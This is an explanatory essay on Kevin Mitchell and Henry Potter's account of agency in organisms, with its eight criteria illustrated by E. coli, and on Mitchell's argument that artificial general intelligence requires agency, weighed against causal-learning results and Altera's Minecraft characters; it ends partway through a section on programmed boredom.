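# Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter on natural and artificial agency and artificial general intelligence

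## What makes a living thing an agent: the joint work of 2022 to 2025

In their account of agency in living things, Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter argue that a whole organism, and not only the molecules or cells inside it, can cause what it does, and that nothing in physics or biology rules this out. Mitchell has since used the account to argue that current AI systems are not agents in the full sense.

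Mitchell is professor of genetics and neuroscience at Trinity College Dublin. Potter, a philosopher with degrees in linguistics and in philosophy and cognitive science, received his doctorate under Mitchell in Trinity's genetics department in 2025. He has also worked as an AI ethics consultant and a cybersecurity researcher, and is now a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Notre Dame. According to the university's *Henry Potter* profile page, his project there concerns "agential character formation", a person's ability to control how their own moral and cognitive character forms. He studies which conditions in a person's situation, development and culture strengthen or undermine this ability, and argues that people should design AI systems and fit them into daily life in ways that support it.

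Here, agency means a system's ability to control its actions on the basis of its own purposes, goals or reasons. This is close to the definition in Potter's doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025). A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text, and today's chatbots run on LLMs. In the industry's usage, an AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal that someone gave it, whether or not it has agency in the sense defined above. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can deal with new problems across the whole range that people can, though definitions differ.

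### The problem of the disappearing agent

When a bacterium swims towards food, is the bacterium itself the cause, or is "the bacterium" only convenient shorthand for a chemical pathway inside it? In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) argue that the bacterium itself is the cause. The view that a whole organism can be a cause is called agent causation, and philosophers trace it to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Many philosophers think it is incoherent, because the causal power must belong to the whole and not be reducible to the parts, yet the parts must supply everything physical that carries it.

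Potter and Mitchell sort the case against agent causation into three arguments, the first of which they call vertical reductionism. Every large-scale description of a thing rests on a small-scale one. For example, a molecule's properties cannot change unless something changes among its atoms. If this dependence continues down to particles or quantum fields, all causation seems to happen there. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked why, if a higher-level feature arises from a physical base, the base cannot cause everything that people attribute to the feature.

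Horizontal reductionism stays at one scale and attributes what an organism does to one of its parts. On this view, a particular circuit or pathway causes a movement, and the rest of the organism is merely where it happens. Event causation, the standard view in the philosophy of action, is a version of this. It holds that a belief and a desire together cause a person's action. Since a person is not identical with any one belief or desire, this leaves the person with no role in causing the action. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

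The remaining argument, external determinism, is that an organism's surroundings cause its movements. If they do, the organism is no more the source of its movements than a leaf in the wind.

### Eight criteria, and one bacterium

Potter and Mitchell answer with a list of eight properties. They argue that a system with all eight would escape all three arguments without breaking any law of physics. They regard each property as necessary and a matter of degree, and do not insist that the list is complete.

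One of their examples, the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, can illustrate every item on the list. It swims in roughly straight runs that last about a second on average. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. As it moves, it responds to changes in chemical concentration, not to absolute levels. When the food signal is rising, it tumbles less often, so runs towards the food last longer, and over many runs the cell drifts towards it.

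The first requirement is *thermodynamic autonomy*. A system must have a physical boundary and stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings. Without a boundary, nobody could tell whether an action began inside or outside the system. In *E. coli*, the boundary is a membrane spanned by receptor proteins. When a food molecule binds to the outer end of a receptor, the protein changes shape and its inner end alters the chemistry of the cell. The signal can cross the membrane without the food entering, and its effect depends on the state of the cell. This weakens external determinism but does not defeat it, because the influences that get through might still dictate what happens next.

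The second criterion, *persistence*, is that a thing must last long enough to cause something. Unlike a rock, which lasts because it is hard, a bacterium lasts through self-maintenance, continually taking in energy and rebuilding the structures that do this work. Its atoms are replaced while its pattern of activity continues, and Potter and Mitchell identify the organism with that pattern. They think this already counts against horizontal reductionism, because it is hard to single out one element as the cause when the pattern consists in the elements keeping one another going.

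The last part of the answer to external determinism is *endogenous activity*. The organism must start some of its activity itself, so that outside events adjust what is already under way. Evidence from animals includes nerve circuits that spontaneously generate the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying, and brain-imaging work in which a task changed activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2% of the background level.

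The bacterium is a better example of agency than Potter and Mitchell's first draft suggested. In the review record published with their paper, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs objected that they kept describing a supposedly active creature as if it merely responded. He pointed out that no particular stimulus sets off a tumble and that the tumble does not aim at anything; tumbling becomes more likely as conditions get worse. Each tumble is therefore an action. Potter and Mitchell rewrote the passage. However, a single random tumble shows activity, not control, and any control the cell has lies in how it adjusts its rate of tumbling.

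Potter and Mitchell's main argument against horizontal reductionism is *holistic integration*. The cell's metabolic state constantly modulates the pathway from receptor to flagellum (the rotating filament that drives the cell), so the same food signal can lead to different swimming. The cell also combines information about acidity, temperature and salt concentration, and in *E. coli* the signalling pathway for heat shock can alter the one for respiration. Biologists know the pathway from receptor to flagellum very well, and Potter and Mitchell point out that it looks like a self-contained chain of causes because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant while they study it.

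A reductionist can accommodate much of this by adding "metabolic state" to the list of parts. To answer this, Mitchell and Potter need more than a long list of influences. What each part does must depend on what all the others are doing, so that no subset of them determines the outcome. The evidence shows that a bacterium's parts are densely interconnected, but it is less clear that they depend on each other to that extent. This is less of a problem for Mitchell and Potter because their criterion can be met to different degrees.

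The next two criteria concern physics. *Low-level indeterminacy* is the claim that the exact physical state of a system at one moment, together with the laws of nature, does not fix its state at the next. The basic equation of quantum mechanics yields a spread of probabilities, and Mitchell and Potter take the actual outcome to be random in principle. Randomness gives an organism no control, but it leaves room for the way a system is organised to affect what happens. An anonymous second reviewer, otherwise enthusiastic, was uneasy about resting so much on indeterminacy and asked for a statement that the argument would survive if physics turned out to be deterministic. In the published paper, Mitchell and Potter acknowledge that interpretations of quantum mechanics differ but still list indeterminacy as a necessary condition, which ties their account, perhaps needlessly, to an unsettled question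 in physics.

The argument relies more heavily on *multiple realisability*, which means that one large-scale state can exist in many different small-scale versions. Suppose a large-scale state A, in its small-scale version a₁, is followed by an outcome X. If a₂, another version of A, replaced a₁, X would still happen. If b₁, a version of a different large-scale state B, replaced it, the outcome might be different. So X requires A but not a₁ specifically. If a cause is something whose absence would have made a difference, then A is the cause of X and a₁ is not. Mitchell and Potter give the example of a neuron that fires when enough input arrives within a short window, whatever the exact timing of each pulse. The same reasoning applies to the bacterium. Very many arrangements of occupied and empty receptors amount to "more food than a moment ago", and the bacterium swims the same way whichever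 one occurs.

The list so far describes a system in which large-scale patterns have causal effects. Potter and Mitchell add *historicity* to explain what makes those patterns the organism's *reasons*. The food signal lengthens a run through a chain of molecules, and the cell contains that chain because ancestors that moved towards this chemical survived more often than those that did not. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes, which set a process off, from structuring causes, which explain why the system contains that process at all. Here the sugar is the triggering cause of the run, and the history of the lineage is the structuring cause. The signal means "good" to the cell because of that history, and a system that acts on such meanings has reasons in Potter and Mitchell's sense, whether or not they are conscious.

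The last criterion, *agent-level normativity*, requires that the reasons belong to the whole system rather than to its parts. A system has normativity if things can go well or badly for it by its own standards. Food is good for the bacterium, not for its flagellum. Natural selection preserves or eliminates whole organisms, so the signals are about the whole organism. Mitchell and Potter use this criterion to reply to event causation. They write, "Neurons do not have beliefs; neural circuits do not have desires." Only an agent can have beliefs and desires, they argue, so these cannot replace the agent as causes.

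Every criterion comes in degrees, so Potter and Mitchell expect different systems to have different agency profiles, with no single score for how much agency each has. They set aside free will, which they consider more demanding and which includes the ability to reason about one's own reasons. They leave open whether only living things could qualify as agents.

### What the thesis adds, and where it draws a line

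Potter's thesis reprints the 2022 paper alongside further articles written in close collaboration with Mitchell. One argues that determinism fails at every level of description, supporting a claim that the 2022 paper mostly assumed. Another answers the worry that an undetermined choice is just luck with a "Principle of Sufficient Control". Under this principle, an agent constrains large-scale events only as far as it needs to and can, without having to control every molecule. When it does not care about the outcome, it may let noise in its nervous system determine the choice.

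In the introduction, which he wrote alone, Potter explains why he thinks AI makes the subject urgent. Developers train LLMs on human writing and optimise them to produce human-like output, so they will seem like agents whether or not they are. He concludes that behaviour alone cannot be a reliable test of agency. He also thinks AI complicates the usual way of assigning blame. When an AI system does harm that its designers could not predict, one can still hold them responsible for knowingly releasing something unpredictable, but this becomes harder to defend if the system controls its own actions.

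In a chapter they wrote as equal authors and first published in 2024, Potter and Mitchell refuse to apply the idea of agency to developing embryos. This makes the chapter the most useful test of how far their theory reaches. Some theorists, prominently the philosopher Denis Walsh, hold that a developing organism actively directs its own development towards its goals. They point to how well embryos recover from disturbance, some even after being split in two, and to species that grow into different forms suited to different environments.

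Potter and Mitchell grant that an embryo is a deeply integrated whole but deny that this makes it the agent of its own growth. They note that any complex system that persists, such as a hurricane or a candle flame, will show some robustness. Theorists who see purpose in development have also looked mainly at cases where it succeeds. Many single mutations wreck development, and sometimes the embryo's own compensating reactions cause the damage, as can happen in the onset of epilepsy. Where flexible development does serve the organism, natural selection already explains it. Water fleas, locusts and aphids can grow into alternative forms, while many close relatives under the same conditions cannot, which suggests that selection built an inherited capacity into particular species. They conclude that the evidence does not support the claims of Walsh and his colleagues if those claims are meant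 literally, and that the claims add nothing to ordinary evolutionary explanation if they are meant only as a helpful way of speaking.

The argument is persuasive, but it comes worryingly close to applying to the bacterium too. Potter and Mitchell describe the embryo's flexibility as a pre-configured "policy" that selection installed, in contrast to a decision made in real time. A critic could describe chemotaxis, the bacterium's steering by chemical signals, in the same words. The bacterium differs in that it adjusts from second to second to what it detects, and acts on its position in the world instead of on its own tissues. But an embryo also has a boundary, maintains itself, is active from within and carries a long evolutionary history, so having the eight properties to some degree evidently does not make everything an organism undergoes an action. The bacterium is probably best placed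 near the bottom of the scale of agency.

### Causes in the brain

*Beyond Mechanism* (Potter and Mitchell, 2025), an article for neuroscientists, starts from optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on and off with light. Experimenters can activate a small group of cells in a mouse and reliably produce a particular behaviour. Such results can lead people to conclude that those cells cause the behaviour in ordinary life, and neuroscientists often write that one set of neurons "drives" another.

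The article's counter-example is a ball that breaks a window. The ball supplies the energy, but the strength of the glass matters too, since stronger glass would not have broken. We can usually ignore such background conditions with windows because they are fixed and familiar, but in a brain they vary from neuron to neuron and change all the time. The strengths of a neuron's connections set what the neuroscientist Peter Tse calls its criteria, the patterns of input it will respond to. Learning alters these criteria over a lifetime, and attention or a new goal can alter them within milliseconds. Switching on a circuit with light therefore reveals a trigger but does not explain why the rest of the system responds to it as it does.

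The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, a published exchange about the article, gives a simple example. An animal learns that a tone means reward, and approaches. The experimenters then reverse the rule so the tone means punishment, and the animal learns to keep away. The hearing areas of the brain send the same signal as before, but the rest of the brain now interprets it differently.

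In the same exchange, the philosopher Aliya Rumana accepted the distinction between triggers and criteria but doubted that it changes much. She thought that criteria explain what a neuron is able to do, and that it can be misleading to class them as causes alongside the firing itself. Mitchell replied that neurons do nothing in isolation, and that new whole-brain recordings make it possible to study how one region interprets another. Rumana answered that researchers usually need to find the trigger before they can find the criteria, and that those in mature research programmes already look for both. She seems to be right about how neuroscientists work. In her example, research on how people stop a movement they have already begun, scientists first located a brain region and then asked what its connections allow it to do.

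### Does "the whole organism did it" add anything?

An obvious objection is that this account only redescribes what the parts did. Every run of the bacterium consists of molecular events, each with molecular causes. "The bacterium turned" may be a useful summary of those events, but it doesn't name a further cause. A respectable position in neuroscience supports this objection. In *Mind Causality*, Rolls (2021) holds that neuronal events and the mental state they amount to happen at the same time, as one computation under two descriptions. On his view, causes operate only within a level, so mental events do not cause brain events, or the reverse. Both referees of the 2022 paper were sympathetic, Brembs openly so, and neither pressed the objection in the published reviews.

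Potter and Mitchell give two replies to the claim that the real causation lies at the lowest level. The first is that molecular processes in cells are noisy, so the microscopic details do not fully determine what happens next, and organisation can make a difference. The second is that the system responds to patterns and is insensitive to most of the detail. The pattern therefore passes the test for a cause, because changing it changes the outcome, while most changes of detail do not.

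The second reply works without relying on noise, which supports the anonymous reviewer's hunch that the case could be made without indeterminacy. But it proves less than the authors want, because it defends large-scale causes in general. A thermostat passes the same test, since the heating comes on because the room is cold, whichever of countless molecular arrangements makes it cold, and no one thinks a thermostat is an agent. To show that an organism is one, the account also has to appeal to the organism's history and to things going well or badly for it as a whole. In The Transmitter, Tse notes that someone outside a thermostat sets its target, while natural selection shaped the targets that bodies pursue.

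A reductionist can also object to the appeal to history. The bacterium's ancestors can affect it today only through the structure they left behind, and a complete description of its present molecules would already include that structure. Potter and Mitchell can rightly reply that no one could learn from such a description why the structure is there or what the food signal is for. Whether this makes history an additional cause, or a better explanation of the causes already present, depends on how broadly one defines "cause". Mitchell wrote more loosely in the exchange that patterns of neural activity have their effects by virtue of what they mean, and also that a pattern's meaning "just is the causal effects it has in the system". Together, these statements are circular. The 2022 paper avoids the circularity by grounding meaning in past survival.

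The complaint can also be read as correct but harmless. Potter and Mitchell write that when all the regions of a brain settle jointly on a course of action, this "just is the agent deciding what to do". If the two are the same thing, the agent does not compete with its parts or need any causal influence beyond theirs, and only the attempt to credit the decision to a single pathway fails. The evidence from bacteria and brains supports this view well. But Potter and Mitchell also make a stronger claim, that the whole has a causal power that does not reduce to its parts. The identity does not establish that claim, and a follower of Kim will still disagree with it.

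## Whether general intelligence requires agency: Mitchell's argument of 2023 and the evidence since

Potter and Mitchell's joint work is about what makes something an agent, not about what makes it intelligent. In the epilogue to *Free Agents*, his book on how free will evolved, Mitchell (2023) links the two. He argues that AI will not become generally intelligent just by taking in data. The argument has four steps:

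1. Intelligence in animals is the ability to act appropriately in new and uncertain situations, using past experience to predict what will happen, including what one's own actions would lead to.
2. Knowing which events tend to go together is not enough for this. One has to know which events cause which.
3. Causal knowledge comes from intervention, that is, from changing something on purpose to see what else changes.
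4. A system that only receives data will therefore not become generally intelligent. It has to act on the world and see how the data change in response.

Mitchell explains the third step with an example in which event Y regularly follows event X. X may cause Y, or Y may merely follow it, as night follows day. However often the sequence repeats, he writes, the only way to know is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. He would accept either robots or "software entities that can act in simulated environments", so a physical body is not required. He concludes only that general intelligence "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency".

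Mitchell adds a separate argument about limited resources. Animals have limited brain tissue, energy, experience and time, so they cannot train on millions of examples or spend hours computing what to do next. He suggests that this pressure may be what drives them to abstract general causal principles from a few experiences. That is plausible, but it supports the need for scarcity more than the need for agency, because a developer could impose scarcity on a wholly passive system by rationing its data and computing power. Scarcity can also favour a fixed reflex that uses few resources over an abstract principle, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

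### Do new situations demand causal knowledge?

A mathematical proof supports the second step. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent could cope with changed circumstances without knowing what causes what. They measure an agent by its regret, the gap between the average payoff of its decisions and that of the best possible decisions. They prove that if regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to the environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions. The model is exact when regret is zero, and when regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

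The proof works by questioning the agent about what it would do if the environment changed in one way with probability *q* and in another way with probability 1 − *q*. At some value of *q*, its preferred decision changes. Enough of these values together determine which variables affect which, and how strongly. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To make good decisions there without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

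Richens and Everitt's theorems assume an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment. No real agent can, and they expect that less robust agents need only a less complete causal model. The theorems also cover only decisions, such as labelling an image, that do not alter the part of the environment on which success depends, so an "agent" in this sense may be a classifier that never acts on anything. The result therefore supports the claim that robust intelligence requires causal knowledge, but not the claim that acquiring this knowledge requires acting.

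A later theorem does cover action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can reach goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, *n* the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, one can recover an estimate P̂ that satisfies

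|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a 50% probability and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within about 0.24 of the true probability if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals, and within about 0.07 if it can handle 101. An agent therefore needs an accurate model of what its actions do to carry out long plans. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results does not need such a model.

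The 2025 proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan had already extended the 2024 theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. The second step of Mitchell's argument is well supported. But these theorems concern what a capable agent must have learned, regardless of how it learned it, so the third step needs its own defence.

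### What watching can reveal

Mitchell writes that the relevant comparisons "often do not arise" for someone who only watches, and then that intervening is "the only way" to know. The second claim is too strong. Richens and Everitt give the standard position that data on two variables cannot settle which causes which without further assumptions about how the data arose. With such assumptions, the data can sometimes settle the question without any intervention.

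*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier statistical work on a case where the direction of causation can be found without an experiment. In this case, the effects are straight-line and the random noise does not follow the bell curve. If X causes Y, the part of Y that X fails to predict is unrelated to X. If you predict X from Y instead, the leftover part is still related to Y. This difference shows which variable is the cause, but someone has to know, or guess, that the world has this form.

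Two studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether language models pick up causal structure in practice, when they are trained only to predict the next word or symbol. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), researchers trained 45 tiny networks of the same general type as an LLM on sequences generated by a hidden common cause. The networks' predictions respected the pattern that such a cause leaves behind, in which its effects give no further information about one another once the cause is known. So they learned real structure from observation alone. However, a chain in which X causes Z and Z causes Y leaves the same pattern as a common cause Z of both X and Y, so the pattern alone isn't enough to work out what happens if someone prevents X.

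Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, found a more worrying problem. He invented a causal network in which each variable's value depends on its direct causes, except that the sign occasionally flips at random. A model reads a list of variables and their values, then predicts the value of one whose causes have already appeared. If the list also includes that variable's effects, they give evidence of whether its sign flipped, so a model that uses them scores better in training but worse when tested on what the causes alone imply. Arpit proved this for an ideal predictor and observed the same behaviour in trained networks. Listing causes before effects in the training data did not fix it.

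His remedy was to train the model on copies of each example in which the variables other than the direct causes had been changed, so that it learns to ignore those variables. In effect, the trainer intervenes for the model. This fits Mitchell's third step fairly well, provided the learner doesn't have to do the intervening itself.

### Learning from other people's experiments

People learn much of what they know about causes by reading. Few, for example, have tested whether smoking causes cancer. Text contains many reports of what happened when somebody changed something, and Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when the reader did not carry it out.

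They tested how far a learner can get this way. The simplest experiment had five variables, A to E, linked by a new causal network in every episode. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating records of the expert's actions. D never influenced E in those records, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act for itself in networks where D was the main influence on E, and asked it to maximise E. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched four simpler strategies, two of them based on correlations alone.

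The learner had therefore acquired a *method* for finding causes, which it could use to find a cause that was absent from its training. In a further test with ten variables, it experimented correctly on combinations it had not encountered before. Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, could work out which feature of some objects (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, the model could solve cases in which the answer was the third, but only when the examples came with explanations or written-out reasoning.

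These were small, well-defined problems, and Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can be much more effective. They also found that the learner still had to intervene at test time to discover a new network. So Mitchell is right that somebody has to do the experiment when the causal fact is new and no convenient assumption is available, but he is wrong if he means that a system has to experiment in order to learn how.

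Choosing the experiment does seem to help people learn from it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a machine that certain objects could switch on. In the harder version, it switched on only when all the right objects were present together. Of those who chose their own tests, 69% identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests and results. A third group planned tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Confusion may explain some of the third group's failures, but the gap between the first two groups is harder to dismiss because they saw the same evidence.

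Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the version in which participants choose their own tests, and stress that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" humans. But they define top humans as those who got everything right, so that group is hard to beat. On the harder rule, 34 of the 51 people found both the objects and the rule. The best model, GPT-5, did so in 22 of 24 trials, and the weakest did so once.

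### Models that learn by acting

The argument is aimed at systems that "only passively receive data", a description that no longer fits the leading models. They still begin by predicting text, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this later training, includes an example. The model receives a faulty software project and a tool that runs any command it writes and returns the output. It may use the tool tens or hundreds of times. At the end, a program runs tests that the original code failed, and the result determines the reward. The developers used about 4,000 such tasks, after removing those the model always or never solved.

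Other environments imitate online services. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in more than 150 simulated domains, where the reward depends partly on whether a database ends up in the right state. In all of these environments the model does what Mitchell asks for. For example, it can change a line of code, run the program again and see whether the error is still there, which is his test of X and Y.

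This kind of learning is expensive and uneven. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that rewards are rare, that it is hard to tell which of many steps earned them, and that a model can come to depend too heavily on the particular software through which it acts. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that training over long tasks can stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. So far, models learn by acting mostly on tasks whose outcomes a computer can check.

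On its face, this evidence supports Mitchell. To make systems more capable, developers gave them ways to act in the kind of simulated environments he had allowed for. Some leading researchers had independently reached a similar view. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) presents a talk by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, about a paper he wrote with David Silver. The paper proposes that systems move from learning from human data to learning from their own interactions. Developers adopted this method because it works, but that does not show that no other method would. A better test would compare the same model with and without training to act, on problems unlike any it had encountered. The Chinchilla experiment comes closest to this, and training on text alone achieved more there than the epilogue would suggest.

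*Intelligence requires agency* (2023), a New Savanna blog post and an early reply to the epilogue, suggested that guessing the next word and being corrected is already a small-scale kind of agency, but that this agency belongs to the training process and not to the finished model, which can no longer change. The first claim is doubtful, because a guess about the next word does not alter the text that follows, so the model has not intervened on anything. The second claim holds less well now. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine what it sees next and how training changes it. After release, its internal settings usually stay fixed, but it can still use the result of one experiment to choose the next, as the learners in the 2023 study did.

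Liu and colleagues tested how well today's models experiment on their own. In their test, a hidden network of variables with meaningless names determines an outcome, and the model has a limited budget for observations and experiments before it must name the outcome's direct causes. A variable may affect the outcome only through another variable, so the model needs to change one while holding the others fixed. When the researchers supplied properly controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right causes in 14 of 15 networks, compared with 9 when the experiments let the other variables change. Across thirteen models, 94.5% of the errors came from how the model gathered evidence rather than how it interpreted it.

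That is roughly what Mitchell would predict of systems that have learned mostly from other people's results. But the limitation is not fixed. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without prompting and identified exactly the right causes every time. Three other models never ran them unprompted. They began to when given a written five-step procedure, but were right in only 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. The study cannot show whether Astra's skill comes from practice at acting or from something else.

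The same test is relevant to the argument from scarcity. With 125 times the budget, one model's success rate rose from 17% to 78%, although it still ran hardly any controlled experiments. When the researchers limited how much data it could buy at once, the share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. Liu and colleagues think this was because the limit happened to impose a sensible sample size that the model would not have chosen by itself. They are probably right, so the results do not establish that plenty makes understanding unnecessary and shortage brings it out.

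### The record on new problems

In 2023 Mitchell supported his case by pointing to the failures of AI systems at the time. He wrote that they were highly specialised and that the right question about an unfamiliar scenario could quickly make even the best of them fail. This is no longer true. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of a varied set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

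AI systems have also succeeded at unfamiliar kinds of work. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

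AI models are still uneven at invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both fell short even though, within their budget, they could act and observe the results as Mitchell's argument calls for. This is compatible with his argument, which treats acting as necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. But the successes and failures of 2026 provide little evidence about whether acting is necessary, because all these systems combine training on text with practice at acting.

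### Acting on the world, and having goals of one's own

The word "agency" in the epilogue's last line can mean acting on the world and observing the result. In Mitchell's joint work with Potter, it also requires that the goals behind the action be the system's own. The argument about X and Y supports only the first meaning. To find out whether X causes Y, a system has to prevent X and observe what happens, and the result will be the same whether the system wanted to know or somebody told it to find out.

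The evidence fits this reading. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent receives its goal as an input, and following instructions counts as pursuing a goal. Developers choose the tests that a coding model has to pass. Even the human volunteers, who learned more because they controlled which tests to run, were working on a problem that the experimenters had set.

Chai and Railton (2025) make a broader case for the link between agency and intelligence in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026. Chai is a computer scientist and Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback and doing all this more or less independently. Because the outcome of an action may contradict the agent's expectation,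 every action is also an experiment, and a system that acts can correct its picture of the world in a way that a passive one cannot. They conclude that agency is a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent.

Their best example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger as its developers removed human input. It learned through action, but without goals of its own, since its developers decided that it should try to win. It also had fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game. The open world offers neither, and Chai and Railton note that robots and other physical agents are still largely in research and early deployment. Moving around in the world was one of the weaknesses Mitchell listed in 2023, and it has been harder to overcome than the others.

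There may still be a case that general intelligence requires goals of one's own, but it needs a premise that the epilogue lacks. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the final goals of present AI systems, whereas natural agents revise theirs, and that fixed responses make an agent less flexible and less inclined to explore. A system that had to wait for someone to pose each problem might never run an experiment that nobody had thought of. Research on children suggests a possible premise. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, studied how children and adults use signs of "empowerment", roughly the degree to which one's actions control what happens, to work out causes and design interventions. They argue that seeking more control leads to a better causal model, which in turn brings more control.

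A drive of this sort would give a learner a reason to experiment without being asked. But a developer could also build the drive in as another reward, and the system would explore just as widely whether or not the drive counted as its own.

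## What current AI systems lack and what an artificial agent would need: 2024 and 2025

One company, Altera, had already built a drive of roughly this kind into its software characters, which get bored when nothing interesting happens. The computational neuroscientist Robert Yang closed his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2023 to concentrate on the company, which makes what he calls digital humans. In November 2024, Altera published a technical report on Project Sid, an experiment in which it placed 1,000 characters in Minecraft, a video game where players dig and build with blocks.

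In *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) interviewed Yang about digital humans and explained what he thought AI lacked. He and Potter do not appear to have written anything together about artificial agency, although Potter's thesis names AGI among the problems that need a scientific account of agency. A comparison of machines with organisms therefore has to rely on Mitchell's own statements and on applying the eight joint criteria to systems the two did not assess.

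### Mitchell's complaints about language models

Mitchell told Yang that scaling up language models would not produce AGI. His reasons were that the models are not alive, have no anchor in the world, do nothing, cannot die and have no goals. He expands on the lack of an anchor in his written introduction for The Transmitter, arguing that a language model relates words only to other words, while the people reading its output connect those words to things.

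He also describes another route to AGI that many people had proposed, in which developers start with simple agents that can cope in some environment and gradually make their control systems more complex, much as evolution did. Yang took a shortcut by building a control system based on principles from cognitive science about memory, choosing actions and pursuing goals flexibly, and connecting each character to ChatGPT.

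Engineers can address Mitchell's complaints that a model "does nothing" and "has no anchor" by connecting it to something it can act on, and developers have since done so on a large scale. His complaints that it isn't alive and can't die are harder to address. Mitchell did not separate these two kinds of complaint, but he was delighted with Yang's characters, which run on the same sort of computer as any chatbot, and he called the approach far more biologically grounded than naive ideas about AGI. In early 2025, he seems to have cared more about how a system is connected and controlled than about what it is made of.

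### How the Minecraft agents work

Each character consists of several modules, most of which are language models with their own instructions. One infers what another character wants, another plans, and another picks the next small action. The modules communicate in ordinary language. Yang said that building a module to guess what others are thinking used to require a special dataset, and the module might still not work with the rest. His team can now write a prompt instead. A filter passes only the important information up to a "cognitive controller", which makes the high-level decisions.

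Mitchell asked how such a character could understand the word "pickaxe". The answer was that an existing software library translates the game's internal codes into English. If the game contains an invented object, the developers can insert an explanation whenever its name comes up. The characters also keep records of whom they have met, since that information could not be in any training data.

Mitchell concluded that when one character asks another for a pickaxe, both know what the word refers to. The word does guide what they do, because a character can ask for the tool, receive it and dig with it. But his conclusion is generous, because no character learned the word by digging. A programmer's dictionary links the word to the tool, and the reasoning comes from the kind of model that Mitchell says does not know what its words mean. If the characters do understand, the difference between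 them and the model alone must lie almost entirely in how the parts are connected.

Yang's conference talk was full of stories about the characters' collective behaviour, but Mitchell says the audience was most interested in the impression that this could be a viable route to AGI. In one example Yang gave Mitchell, Altera's chief technology officer found torches planted all over the ground and traced them to a missing-persons report. Some characters could not find certain villagers and told the mayor, who decided on a search party. The mayor's son had recently converted to a religion devoted to pasta, whose priest was planning an event. The son combined the search party with the event and persuaded others to plant torches so the lost villagers could find their way home.

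Nobody scripted the characters' plan, but their motives came from the prompts. The developers had told one character to spread the pasta religion, another to run the town, and all of them to be sociable. People also readily see purpose in what they watch. Potter describes a 1995 experiment in which infants watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach another object. When the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped, as if they had expected it to take the direct route to its goal. If a circle can seem to have a purpose, a talking villager with a torch certainly will, so the story is better evidence of flexible planning than of agency.

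### Is programmed boredom a motive?

Boredom in these characters is a single number that rises with time and falls whenever something interesting happens. When it reaches a threshold, the controller receives the message "You feel bored" and can change what the character is doing. Until then, the controller has no access to the number.

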